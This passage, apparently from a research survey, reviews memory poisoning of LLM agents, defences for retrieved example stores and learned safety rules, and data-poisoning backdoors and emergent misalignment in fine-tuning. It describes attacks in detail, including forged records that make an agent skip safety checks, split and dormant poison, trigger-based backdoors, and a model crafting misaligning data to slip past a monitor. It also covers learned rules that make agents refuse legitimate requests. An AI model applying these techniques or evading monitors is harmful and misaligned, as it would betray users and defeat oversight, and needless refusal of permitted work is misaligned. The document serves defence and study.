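Amazon responded that developers should never use these default permissions in a production system. Some probably do anyway, since starter kits are meant to spare developers this kind of setup. If an agent with these permissions were compromised, it could write false episodes for other agents to follow. Unit 42 reported the permissions as a risk, not as something attackers had used.

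### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Estimating how often memory poisoning succeeds requires knowing how many people encountered an attack and how many it affected. Microsoft's count of 50 prompts provides neither number, because one prompt may have gone to ten people or to a million. For example, if the prompts appeared in 10,000 emails, 2% of recipients clicked, and assistants saved the instruction half the time, the attack would have altered 100 memories. With a million emails and the same rates, it would have altered 10,000, and Microsoft's published figures are compatible with either total.

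Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails, and a company that suffers an attack may prefer to keep quiet. Outside researchers can test ChatGPT or Claude Code far more easily than a private example store inside a bank or hospital, so the public record mostly covers popular assistants and contains very little about the systems where poisoned demonstrations would matter most. Its information on the popular assistants may also be outdated, because OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their products by the time Radware and Cisco published.

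Most of the firms behind these reports sell security tools. Unit 42 recommends several Palo Alto Networks products, Radware invites readers to test its new agent security service, and Microsoft supplies searches for users of its Defender software. These firms have a reason to emphasise the danger, so their claims about how widespread or serious the problem is deserve more doubt than their demonstrations. The company that handles bug reports for OpenAI reproduced Radware's attack, and Anthropic changed Claude Code in response to Cisco's.

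Summaries of the reports can introduce further errors. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports over 50 companies, apparently a confusion of the 50 prompts with the 31 companies that wrote them. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) describes data thefts that "had already occurred", although Radware described only its own tests. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database without checking the original reports could count a demonstration as a real attack.

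Industry groups treat the risk as serious. OWASP includes memory and context poisoning in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (Vectorize, *OWASP ASI06*, 2026), and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists memory poisoning as a technique. These lists help developers decide what to test, but they don't measure how common an attack is. Vectorize, a software company, also quotes attack success rates of 80% to over 99% from academic studies, which are near the top of the range in the attack tests. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still introduced the technique to businesses as something researchers were warning about.

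The lack of public cases of poisoned demonstrations is only weak evidence that they are rare. Microsoft suggests that companies look for attacks by searching links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". A false refund case in an example store need not contain such words, and if it led the assistant to wrongly approve a refund, the approval would look like an ordinary model mistake. Unless the shop records which examples were in each prompt, its staff may be unable to tell the difference.

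## Tests of defences for example stores

Developers can try to stop a bad example before an agent saves it, when the retriever returns it, or when the model acts on it. Most defences so far act at retrieval, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). Several of them work well against attacks that researchers chose in advance, but very few tests let an attacker see how the defence responds and try again.

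Test results can depend heavily on whether the attack adapts to the model's responses. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect such requests. The filter cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts written in advance from 25.6% to 8.2%. AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that revises its prompts in light of the model's responses, succeeded 98.0% of the time without the filter and 97.9% with it.

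### Checks before a record is saved

A provenance label shows where a stored example came from, such as the developer, a user, a web page or the agent itself. A write gate can then apply stricter rules to examples from less trusted sources. This works only if an attacker can't forge the label. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted records that falsely named the agent as their source, and a simple provenance check let them through.

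*MemLineage* (2026) addresses forgery by signing each label cryptographically. It also links every record an agent writes to the material the agent drew on. These links are needed because an agent's summary of a malicious web page really is the agent's own work, and its text may look like any other summary. They could also help a developer who finds one planted record trace the later records that came from it. The survey describes a similar feature in Zep Agent Skills, which links each part of a skill to the task records that support it and withdraws the skill from search if somebody deletes one of those records.

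Provenance doesn't show whether a record is correct, so some defences also give each record a trust score. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested one on a health-record agent. A guard model first scored each new record from 0 to 1 based on the safety of its code, its relevance to the question and whether its answer matched the known correct one. The system then checked for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient's data to another. It saved only records with high scores.

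The score then declined with age, and the retriever ignored records whose scores had fallen below a threshold. If a score halves every 90 days and the threshold is 0.5, a record that starts at 1.0 stays in use for 90 days, while one that starts at 0.6 lasts about 24. Like the deletion rules in the long simulations, this removes some stale records, but it removes a poisoned record sooner than a good one only if the poisoned record started with a lower score.

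The researchers sent 101 poisoned requests to each of two agents. In each run, the same model served as agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Records considered for saving | 23 | 151 |
| Records saved | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned records saved | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of rejected records | 0 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Scores of saved records | none saved | all 1.0 |

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, because a strict one blocks everything and a loose one misses subtle poison. However, they used the default settings in both runs, so the contrast comes from the models, not the thresholds. Calibration would not have helped Gemini, because it gave the 54 poisoned records and the 28 clean ones the same score. GPT-4o-mini's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that saves nothing gets no benefit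 from having a memory. The memory check itself blocked only two of the poisoned requests, and the guard had probably stopped most of the others earlier.

The attacker in this test did not adapt, and the attack's wording was not especially subtle. The 54 poisoned records contained the label "Knowledge:", which the researchers' own design for screening requests lists as a warning sign. The scoring also used known correct answers, which a real hospital assistant would not have for new questions.

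Scores of this kind seem useful when nobody is attacking. *MemGuard* (2026) stores a verifier's judgments with each record and uses them to rank, merge and retire records. On four sets of agent tasks, it beat the strongest earlier memory system in all 16 comparisons, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

### Records that become harmful later

*MemPoison* uses 1,227 test cases and ten models to measure a structural weakness in write gates that examine one record at a time. In the first and simplest group of cases, a single record is openly false, such as a claim that a company's software has moved to an attacker's address. In the second group, the attacker splits the claim across several records that each look harmless. The attacker might state in one record that there are two environments, in another that the new one is faster, and in a third what its address is. In the third group, a record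 has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as preparing the monthly financial report.

The table shows how often the planted records led to the attacker's intended answer, in percent, averaged over the ten models. Memory sanitisation is the benchmark's version of Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' method.

| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Dormant until triggered | All |
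|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Language model judges each new record | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| Source reliability at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Combined defence | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check blocked about 90% of otherwise successful attacks from single records, but only 56% of those from split records and 64% of those from dormant ones, which still makes it worth using. Ranking retrieved records by source reliability worked well only on split records. Split-record attacks usually need every piece to reach the prompt, so keeping out one can be enough to stop them. When all the pieces got through, they caused the bad answer in 83.6% of cases. Combining a check before saving, an anomaly filter and reranking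 at retrieval worked better than any single method. None of the defences in the table lowered accuracy on clean tasks by more than 1.5 points.

The researchers fixed the cases in advance, so no attacker rewrote a record after a gate had rejected it. However, some dormant records were not very well disguised. One tells the agent to blind-copy the financial report to an outside address, and a stricter gate could reasonably reject it. The 27.8% may therefore partly reflect weak gates and not only the limits of checking records one by one.

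Karamchandani and colleagues tested a write gate against an informed attacker. Their attack plants records that describe a safety check as already complete, so that the agent skips it. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in every trial on a health-record agent. SENTINEL, a gate that checks for signs of forged reasoning, reduced the success rate to zero and rejected none of 326 legitimate records. When the researchers reworded the forged records to avoid the patterns it checks for, SENTINEL no longer gave significant protection. This test was preliminary, but it is a good reason to distrust a 0% attack success rate from any gate that relies on recognising particular wording.

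### Comparison and repair at retrieval

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, proposed checking retrieved records against one another. For each record, the system works out the reasoning that the record would lead the agent to follow. It then removes records whose reasoning differs from the consensus and saves the lesson in a separate memory. *A-MemGuard* presents this as a way to break the cycle in which one bad result becomes a precedent for the next.

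In the refund shop, the altered blender case would stand out beside the toaster and cracked jug cases because only it skips the order number. But if the attacker plants two similar cases and the retriever returns both with one genuine case, the genuine one becomes the outlier. A correct exception could also be at risk. The kettle case, in which the assistant declines a refund because of the date, might look anomalous beside two cases that end in refunds.

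Karamchandani and colleagues exploited A-MemGuard's reliance on a majority by adding forged records that supported one another. Their attack on the health-record agent succeeded in all 50 trials against A-MemGuard, both in a version that used simple rules and in one that used a language model as judge. The attack succeeded less often on the other two agents, even without a defence. A-MemGuard also needs several records to compare. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted it for another set of tests, had to skip the comparison whenever there was only one record. A-MemGuard would therefore not protect an agent that retrieves a single example per task, as the driving agent did in the long simulations.

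ExpGuard instead estimates what will happen if the agent uses a record, and tries to repair the record if the risk is too high. It applies to lessons distilled from past tasks. Chen and colleagues trained its risk predictor on pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair started from the same point in the same task, but one agent had the original lesson and the other had a version with the guidance neutralised. They labelled the two kinds of risk separately:

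attack risk = 1 if the attack succeeds only with the original lesson, otherwise 0;

task risk = 1 if the agent completes the legitimate task only with the neutralised lesson, otherwise 0.

The predictor takes as input the lesson, the current task and a provenance graph, which links the lesson to the earlier actions it came from, what the agent observed, and the files those actions read or changed. If either predicted risk reaches a threshold, a language model rewrites the lesson for the current task. ExpGuard then estimates the risk again and gives the agent the new version only if the risk is below the threshold. For example, a lesson that equates cleanup with clearing the whole workspace could become one about removing temporary files.

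Chen and colleagues compared ExpGuard with other defences on three sets of agent tasks. The table shows attack success rates in percent. In the "rewriting" column, Claude Opus 5.5 audited and rewrote the lessons without the risk predictor.

| Attack | Tasks | No defence | A-MemGuard | Rewriting | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson altered directly | STATE-Bench | 53.8 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 10.9 |
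| | AppWorld | 44.6 | 24.7 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| | MemoryArena | 62.3 | 19.8 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Forged experience (MemoryGraft) | STATE-Bench | 49.7 | 15.3 | 26.4 | 12.6 |
| | AppWorld | 56.8 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 16.8 |
| | MemoryArena | 67.9 | 10.9 | 27.3 | 8.8 |
| Poison that acts in a later task | STATE-Bench | 57.4 | 17.2 | 32.8 | 14.4 |
| | AppWorld | 52.7 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 26.5 |
| | MemoryArena | 71.6 | 20.3 | 39.2 | 17.5 |

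ExpGuard had the lowest attack success rate in every row, and agents that used it also completed the most legitimate tasks. In the first row, task completion rose from 33.1% to 69.5%. For forged experience and delayed poison, however, its attack success rate was only 2 to 4 points lower than A-MemGuard's. Its worst result was for delayed poison on AppWorld, where 26.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 29.1% for A-MemGuard.

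Unlike the trust-score test, this experiment varied the threshold. The STATE-Bench results given here are averages over the three attacks. A threshold of zero withheld every lesson, and no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 13.1% of its tasks. Attacks succeeded 57.2% of the time at a threshold of 0.99. Task completion peaked at 67.2% with a threshold of 0.085, where 12.6% of attacks succeeded. The best threshold was slightly different for each set of tasks, so a developer would need to test thresholds on realistic attacks and ordinary tasks to choose one.

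ExpGuard added about 10 seconds to each task, compared with 13 for A-MemGuard. In the main tests, Chen and colleagues used existing attacks that they adapted to the benchmarks but not to the defence. An attacker who could query the predictor might find lessons that score just below the threshold. The predictor already missed some risky lessons, finding only 69–76% of them when the researchers allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless ones.

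### Checks on what the model does

If a bad example reaches the prompt and influences the model, a developer can still block the resulting action. One method uses a second model to check each action against safety rules. Le and colleagues tested one such defence, GuardAgent, on coding tasks. When the attacker hid instructions in material that the agent read, GuardAgent cut attack success from 89.7% to 28.0%. When the user was malicious, it cut attack success only from 95.0% to 92.6%. They explain that a malicious user's request still appears to serve the user's task if the guard checks one action at a time.

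These tests did not use poisoned examples, but a bad refund case would probably cause the same difficulty. Sending a refund is a normal part of the assistant's job, so the action itself doesn't show that the assistant copied a planted record. The single refusal placed at the end of the prompt also acts at this stage, but researchers tested it on openly harmful requests, and a refund request isn't openly harmful.

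A conventional program could be more reliable here. The shop's payment software could reject any refund that lacks a valid order number or goes to a card other than the one used for the purchase, whatever the assistant decides. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest a similar check for patient records, in which the system would compare any redirection with a fixed database. An attacker can't get round such a rule by rewording a record. But it protects only the actions the developer thought to restrict, and many harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, don't pass through a payment system or a database.

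### Safety rules learned from attacks

Self-Evolving Defense (SED) uses a store of written rules as the safeguard. It creates these rules from successful attacks, whereas DARD added attacked inputs with their correct labels to an example store. After an agent finishes a task, a judge model reads everything the agent did. If the judge finds harm, another model writes a rule that describes when it applies, what to look for and how to respond. SED groups related rules under more general ones. For each new request, it retrieves three rules by similarity, along with the general rules above them, and adds them all to the agent's instructions.

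Le and colleagues tested SED against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two programs that revise their prompts in response to the defended agent. The table shows attack success in percent. SafeHarbor is the earlier system with rules written before deployment.

| Agent's model | Attack | No defence | SafeHarbor | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 93.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
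| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

This is some of the best evidence for any defence in this area, because the attackers could adapt. SED's advantage over SafeHarbor was much smaller with the two models that were already harder to attack. The attackers also had a fixed number of attempts and tried to get harmful answers, not to corrupt the rules.

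A further experiment on DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared stored cases with rules. When SED retrieved only records of past successful attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning those records into rules reduced it to 28.1%, and grouping the rules reduced it to 17.8%. General rules protected the agent better than specific cases, but they also apply to more requests, some of which may be legitimate.

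SED caused a little over-refusal even without an attack on its store. In one test on harmless tasks, 14 rules learned from harmful tasks raised over-refusal from 0% to 5.1%. Membrane also tended to refuse more harmless requests as it learned, although its rules describe harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When Choi and colleagues exposed it to attacks of a kind it had not seen and let it write new rules, false refusals rose in 11 of 12 trials. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests it let through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

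Choi and colleagues also tried to poison Membrane's rules, in some tests to make it accept harmful requests and in others to make it refuse harmless ones. The first attacker could only influence the feedback Membrane learns from. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the share of harmful requests Membrane let through rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, and false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The retriever returned poisoned rules for fewer than 8% of requests, and a relevance check removed over a third of those.

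The second attacker could write rules directly into the store. At the same poisoning rate, false refusals reached 32.1%, but still only 2.1% of harmful requests got through. Giving unvetted rules less weight brought false refusals back to 10.8%. Membrane ranks rules by similarity multiplied by a weight, so an unvetted rule with a similarity of 0.95 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.095 and ranks below almost any trusted rule. This helps against rules that bypassed the normal learning process, but it may not help when an attacker gets the system to write the bad rule itself, since that rule would have a legitimate origin.

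The second attacker knew the format of the rules, but neither attacker could see the guard's own instructions. Choi and colleagues leave out an attacker who knows both the format and the instructions and writes deceptive descriptions of harmless requests. Such an attacker might be able to weaken the guard instead of just making it refuse too much.

### A successful attack that taught the wrong lesson

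Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed that SED can write a harmful rule without anyone tampering with its store. They used an agent built on a Nemotron model in a simulated Slack workspace. Hidden text in material the agent read contained an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent did so. SED's judge correctly labelled this harmful.

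A good rule would have told the agent to ignore requests for access that come from untrusted text. SED sometimes wrote a much broader rule that treated adding or inviting people as unsafe in itself. The agent then refused when its own user asked it to add a colleague.

Noor and Jiang repeated the experiment ten times, each time with five legitimate requests about members and invitations. For comparison, they used SED with a memory that included one ordinary attack but not this one.

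| | SED before this attack | SED after this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one such refusal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The original attack failed in all 60 later trials, so SED would have looked perfect in a test that measured only attack success. The agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks in a second batch of ten runs, compared with 36% in the first, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but there was a loss in every run of both batches. Additional attacks didn't make the rule broader. Later harmless use raised completion to about 60–65%, but the rule remained in memory and the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

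The effect also appeared with gpt-oss-120b, but it was weaker and less consistent. Three other models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted the hidden instructions, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from and they were completely protected in these tests. But the tests were small. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each resisted all eight attempts in Slack, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 30%. Even a low rate could be a problem, because a single success is enough. At a 5% rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts.

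Noor and Jiang used SED's own judge to decide which episodes to learn from. They report that the released code for the same benchmark instead uses the benchmark's answer key, which no deployed system would have. In separate tests of harmless but sensitive tasks, with no attacker, the judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. SED can then learn to refuse those actions. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

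Five more direct attacks on SED failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's instructions copied into a rule, but SED wrote a general defensive rule instead.
- They added extra records to push a useful rule out of retrieval, but the rule still ranked highly because it was relevant.
- They added related rules in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe one, but the merged rules kept or strengthened the protection.
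- They put false reports of harmful actions into the text that tools returned. The judge relied on what the agent had actually done and was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They split a harmful result into steps that looked harmless separately, and the judge recognised the harm in all three cases.

The last result contrasts with the split records in MemPoison. SED's judge reads a whole task after it finishes, while a write gate often sees only one piece. Three cases are too few to show that the judge is reliable, and Noor and Jiang don't report searching for stronger versions of the attacks that failed.

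They also tested two ways to stop SED from writing rules that are too broad. The first, borrowed from Membrane, gives the model that writes the rule a similar harmless case along with the attack. The second, a write gate for rules, checks whether a new rule makes an exception for requests from the agent's own user and tries the rule on eight generated requests that should be allowed. If the rule is too broad, a model rewrites it up to twice. The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks completed.

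| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, no fix | 52% | 44% |
| With a similar harmless case | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate for broad rules | 88% | 60% |
| Without the attack | 100% | 100% |

The original attack failed every time with either fix. The gate did slightly better with Nemotron and the harmless case did better with gpt-oss-120b, so neither is clearly preferable. The gate has the practical advantage that nobody has to choose a suitable harmless case by hand. Even when the rule contained the right exception, the agent still refused some requests that resembled the attack because it applied the rule too cautiously. Noor and Jiang tested both fixes on the same attack and did not test attacks designed to get around them.

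A developer could also stop SED from learning after a trial period. In a separate test on GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues found that X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of harmful requests without SED, 13.4% with rules frozen after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when SED kept learning. Freezing the rules kept most of the protection and would prevent later attacks from adding bad ones. Someone would still have to check the frozen rules for any that are too broad, and the developer would have to update them by hand as new attacks appear.

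## Fine-tuning under the same attacks

A user who can add a record to an agent's memory usually can't change the model's weights, so fine-tuning may be a safer way to teach a model an important behaviour than retrieved examples. But an attacker can still try to poison the model by getting text into its training data, which developers often take from public websites, shared datasets, users' conversations or the outputs of other models.

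Many such attacks aim to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests may not detect the backdoor.

### How much poison training needs

In 2023, Wan and colleagues showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples in instruction-tuning data could make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks. In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data for pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after later safety training.

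*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. If attackers had to poison a fixed share, they would need more text as training sets grew, since 0.1% of a trillion words is a billion words. In models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, while 100 were generally too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest training run, about 1/600 of the earlier 0.1%. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that 250 documents might not be enough to teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data.

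Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and adding clean data made little difference.

More complicated behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make an agent based on Qwen3-4B secretly call an extra tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, and it became common from about 1,000. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed (the source of chance in each run), and the training statistics didn't predict it. Clean data taught the agent to behave normally without the trigger, which hid the backdoor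 but didn't prevent it.

Safety filters are also vulnerable to data poisoning. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied a type of filter that Anthropic developed to block jailbreaks. The same small number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor regardless of how much data they used to train the filter. A developer who protects an example store with a trained filter therefore has to keep both the store and the filter's training data clean.

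*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* concluded that an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, because 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. This comparison alone doesn't show that, since the results would also match if the attack needed some fixed number of poisoned examples below 2,000. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible.

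Attacks on example stores have worked with far fewer poisoned items. AgentPoison used 20 records or fewer, and MemoryDojo planted a single piece of text. Fine-tuning seems to raise the number an attacker needs by a factor of ten or more, although the experiments had different aims and models. This protection is useful if a developer writes the training data in-house, but much less so if the data comes from websites anyone can edit, where planting a few hundred documents may be quite easy.

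### Misalignment behind contextual cues

Training data can also cause hidden harm even when nobody has chosen a trigger. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Three common remedies are mixing the bad data with good data, training the model on good data afterwards, and using an inoculation prompt. An inoculation prompt requests or excuses the bad behaviour during training, so that the model learns to misbehave only when it receives that prompt.

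*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that all three remedies can leave a model misaligned when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of eight questions. When they changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

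The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful chat in different proportions, then asked the eight questions with and without a coding prompt. This harmless prompt only told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | No coding prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
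|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Good data almost eliminated misalignment on standard questions. With the coding prompt, however, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by less than three percentage points.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 examples of harmless chat, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the coding prompt was only 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

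Inoculation prompts had mixed results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests in the same format as those 90 answers. In nine of ten runs, an inoculation prompt about role-play almost eliminated this behaviour when the model had no system prompt. But repeating the inoculation prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced substantial rates. A differently worded inoculation prompt was much safer, because the persona returned only when the system prompt was very similar to it.

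Training a model on its own outputs also helped, and is closer to how developers use reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When they later repeated that prompt, 11.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them.

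These results matter for example stores because retrieved examples could supply the cue. A coding assistant with a store of past programming tasks would receive code in almost every prompt. If its training data included insecure code, even clean examples might bring out the misalignment, and a safety test without the store would miss it. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, but developers can guard against this risk with little effort by running safety tests with the same kind of retrieved examples that the product will use.

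It may also be possible to predict which prompts will draw harmful answers, since narrow fine-tuning does most harm on prompts that resemble its training data. Li and colleagues measured this resemblance in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a prompt's distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the answers became. This figure is inflated because they chose the best-performing layer of each model, but many other layers showed the same pattern. When they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, distance made no difference. Misbehaviour from training may therefore vary more between prompts than misbehaviour from a direct instruction. A set of in-context examples is neither training nor a direct instruction, so the comparison gives only a hint about example stores.

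Even so, the harm from fine-tuning can extend well beyond the subject of the training data. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment fits narrow bad data better than misalignment confined to that subject does, and is harder to disturb. A poisoned refund record mostly affects requests that retrieve it, whereas training on many bad refunds could in principle affect the model's answers to medical questions.

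### Training data that passes a screen

Developers usually screen training data before using it, much as a write gate screens new records. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic. They asked a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

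The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a copy of the monitor, which an outside attacker would rarely have, and Anthropic uses other defences as well. The experiment therefore shows that harmful data can get past a good monitor, but not that such data is common in real training sets. Similarly, in testing, the write gate SENTINEL stopped every forged record until researchers reworded them. Moving a behaviour from a store into the weights still requires a reliable screen, and it makes screening mistakes harder to reverse.

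### Clean data that activates a backdoor

A developer who distrusts a data screen could train a test model on a suspicious batch and see what it learns. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this test can fail too. In their experiments, some poisoned data had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data.

The simplest experiment used lists of numbers. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A model fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael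 and never otherwise.

Extra training alone did not cause this. Training on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data removes an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so either could explain the German. The task takes up much more of each example than the name does, so training links German mainly to the task, and the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation.

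They express this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

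| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The formula fits the general pattern, including the need for a minimum amount of poison. But it can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor without clean data when fine-tuned on 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

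Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task, under an inoculation prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary assistant prompt stayed at 4.5%. They report each run at its worst point during training, so a typical model from these runs might be somewhat safer.

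The type of clean data mattered a lot. Replacing the clean answers with general instructions lowered the 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%. In the German experiment, general instructions eliminated the effect. This may help explain why Souly and colleagues saw little effect from clean data, although they also used poison strong enough to work without help from clean data.

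Clean records had the opposite effect in several attacks on agent memory, where they protected the agent by displacing poisoned records from the prompt. A prompt holds a limited number of records, but training has no such limit, so the model learns from the poisoned and clean examples together. A developer can't assume that diluting poisoned records with clean ones will help a training set just because it helps a memory store.

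In their language experiments, Clarke and colleagues used two small models and data they built for the purpose, and they nearly always trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Nobody has shown the effect in a large commercial model. Developers should still test the final mixture as well as each batch, and they could remove names, templates and other marks that identify where each example came from. Clarke and colleagues suggest the second measure but have not tested it.

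### Finding and removing a trained behaviour

A developer has to infer a trained behaviour from what the model does. Audits can work when the behaviour is obvious. In Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a human auditor working with an automated agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage the company from two harmless ones. The sabotage was overt, so this was an easier test than finding a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

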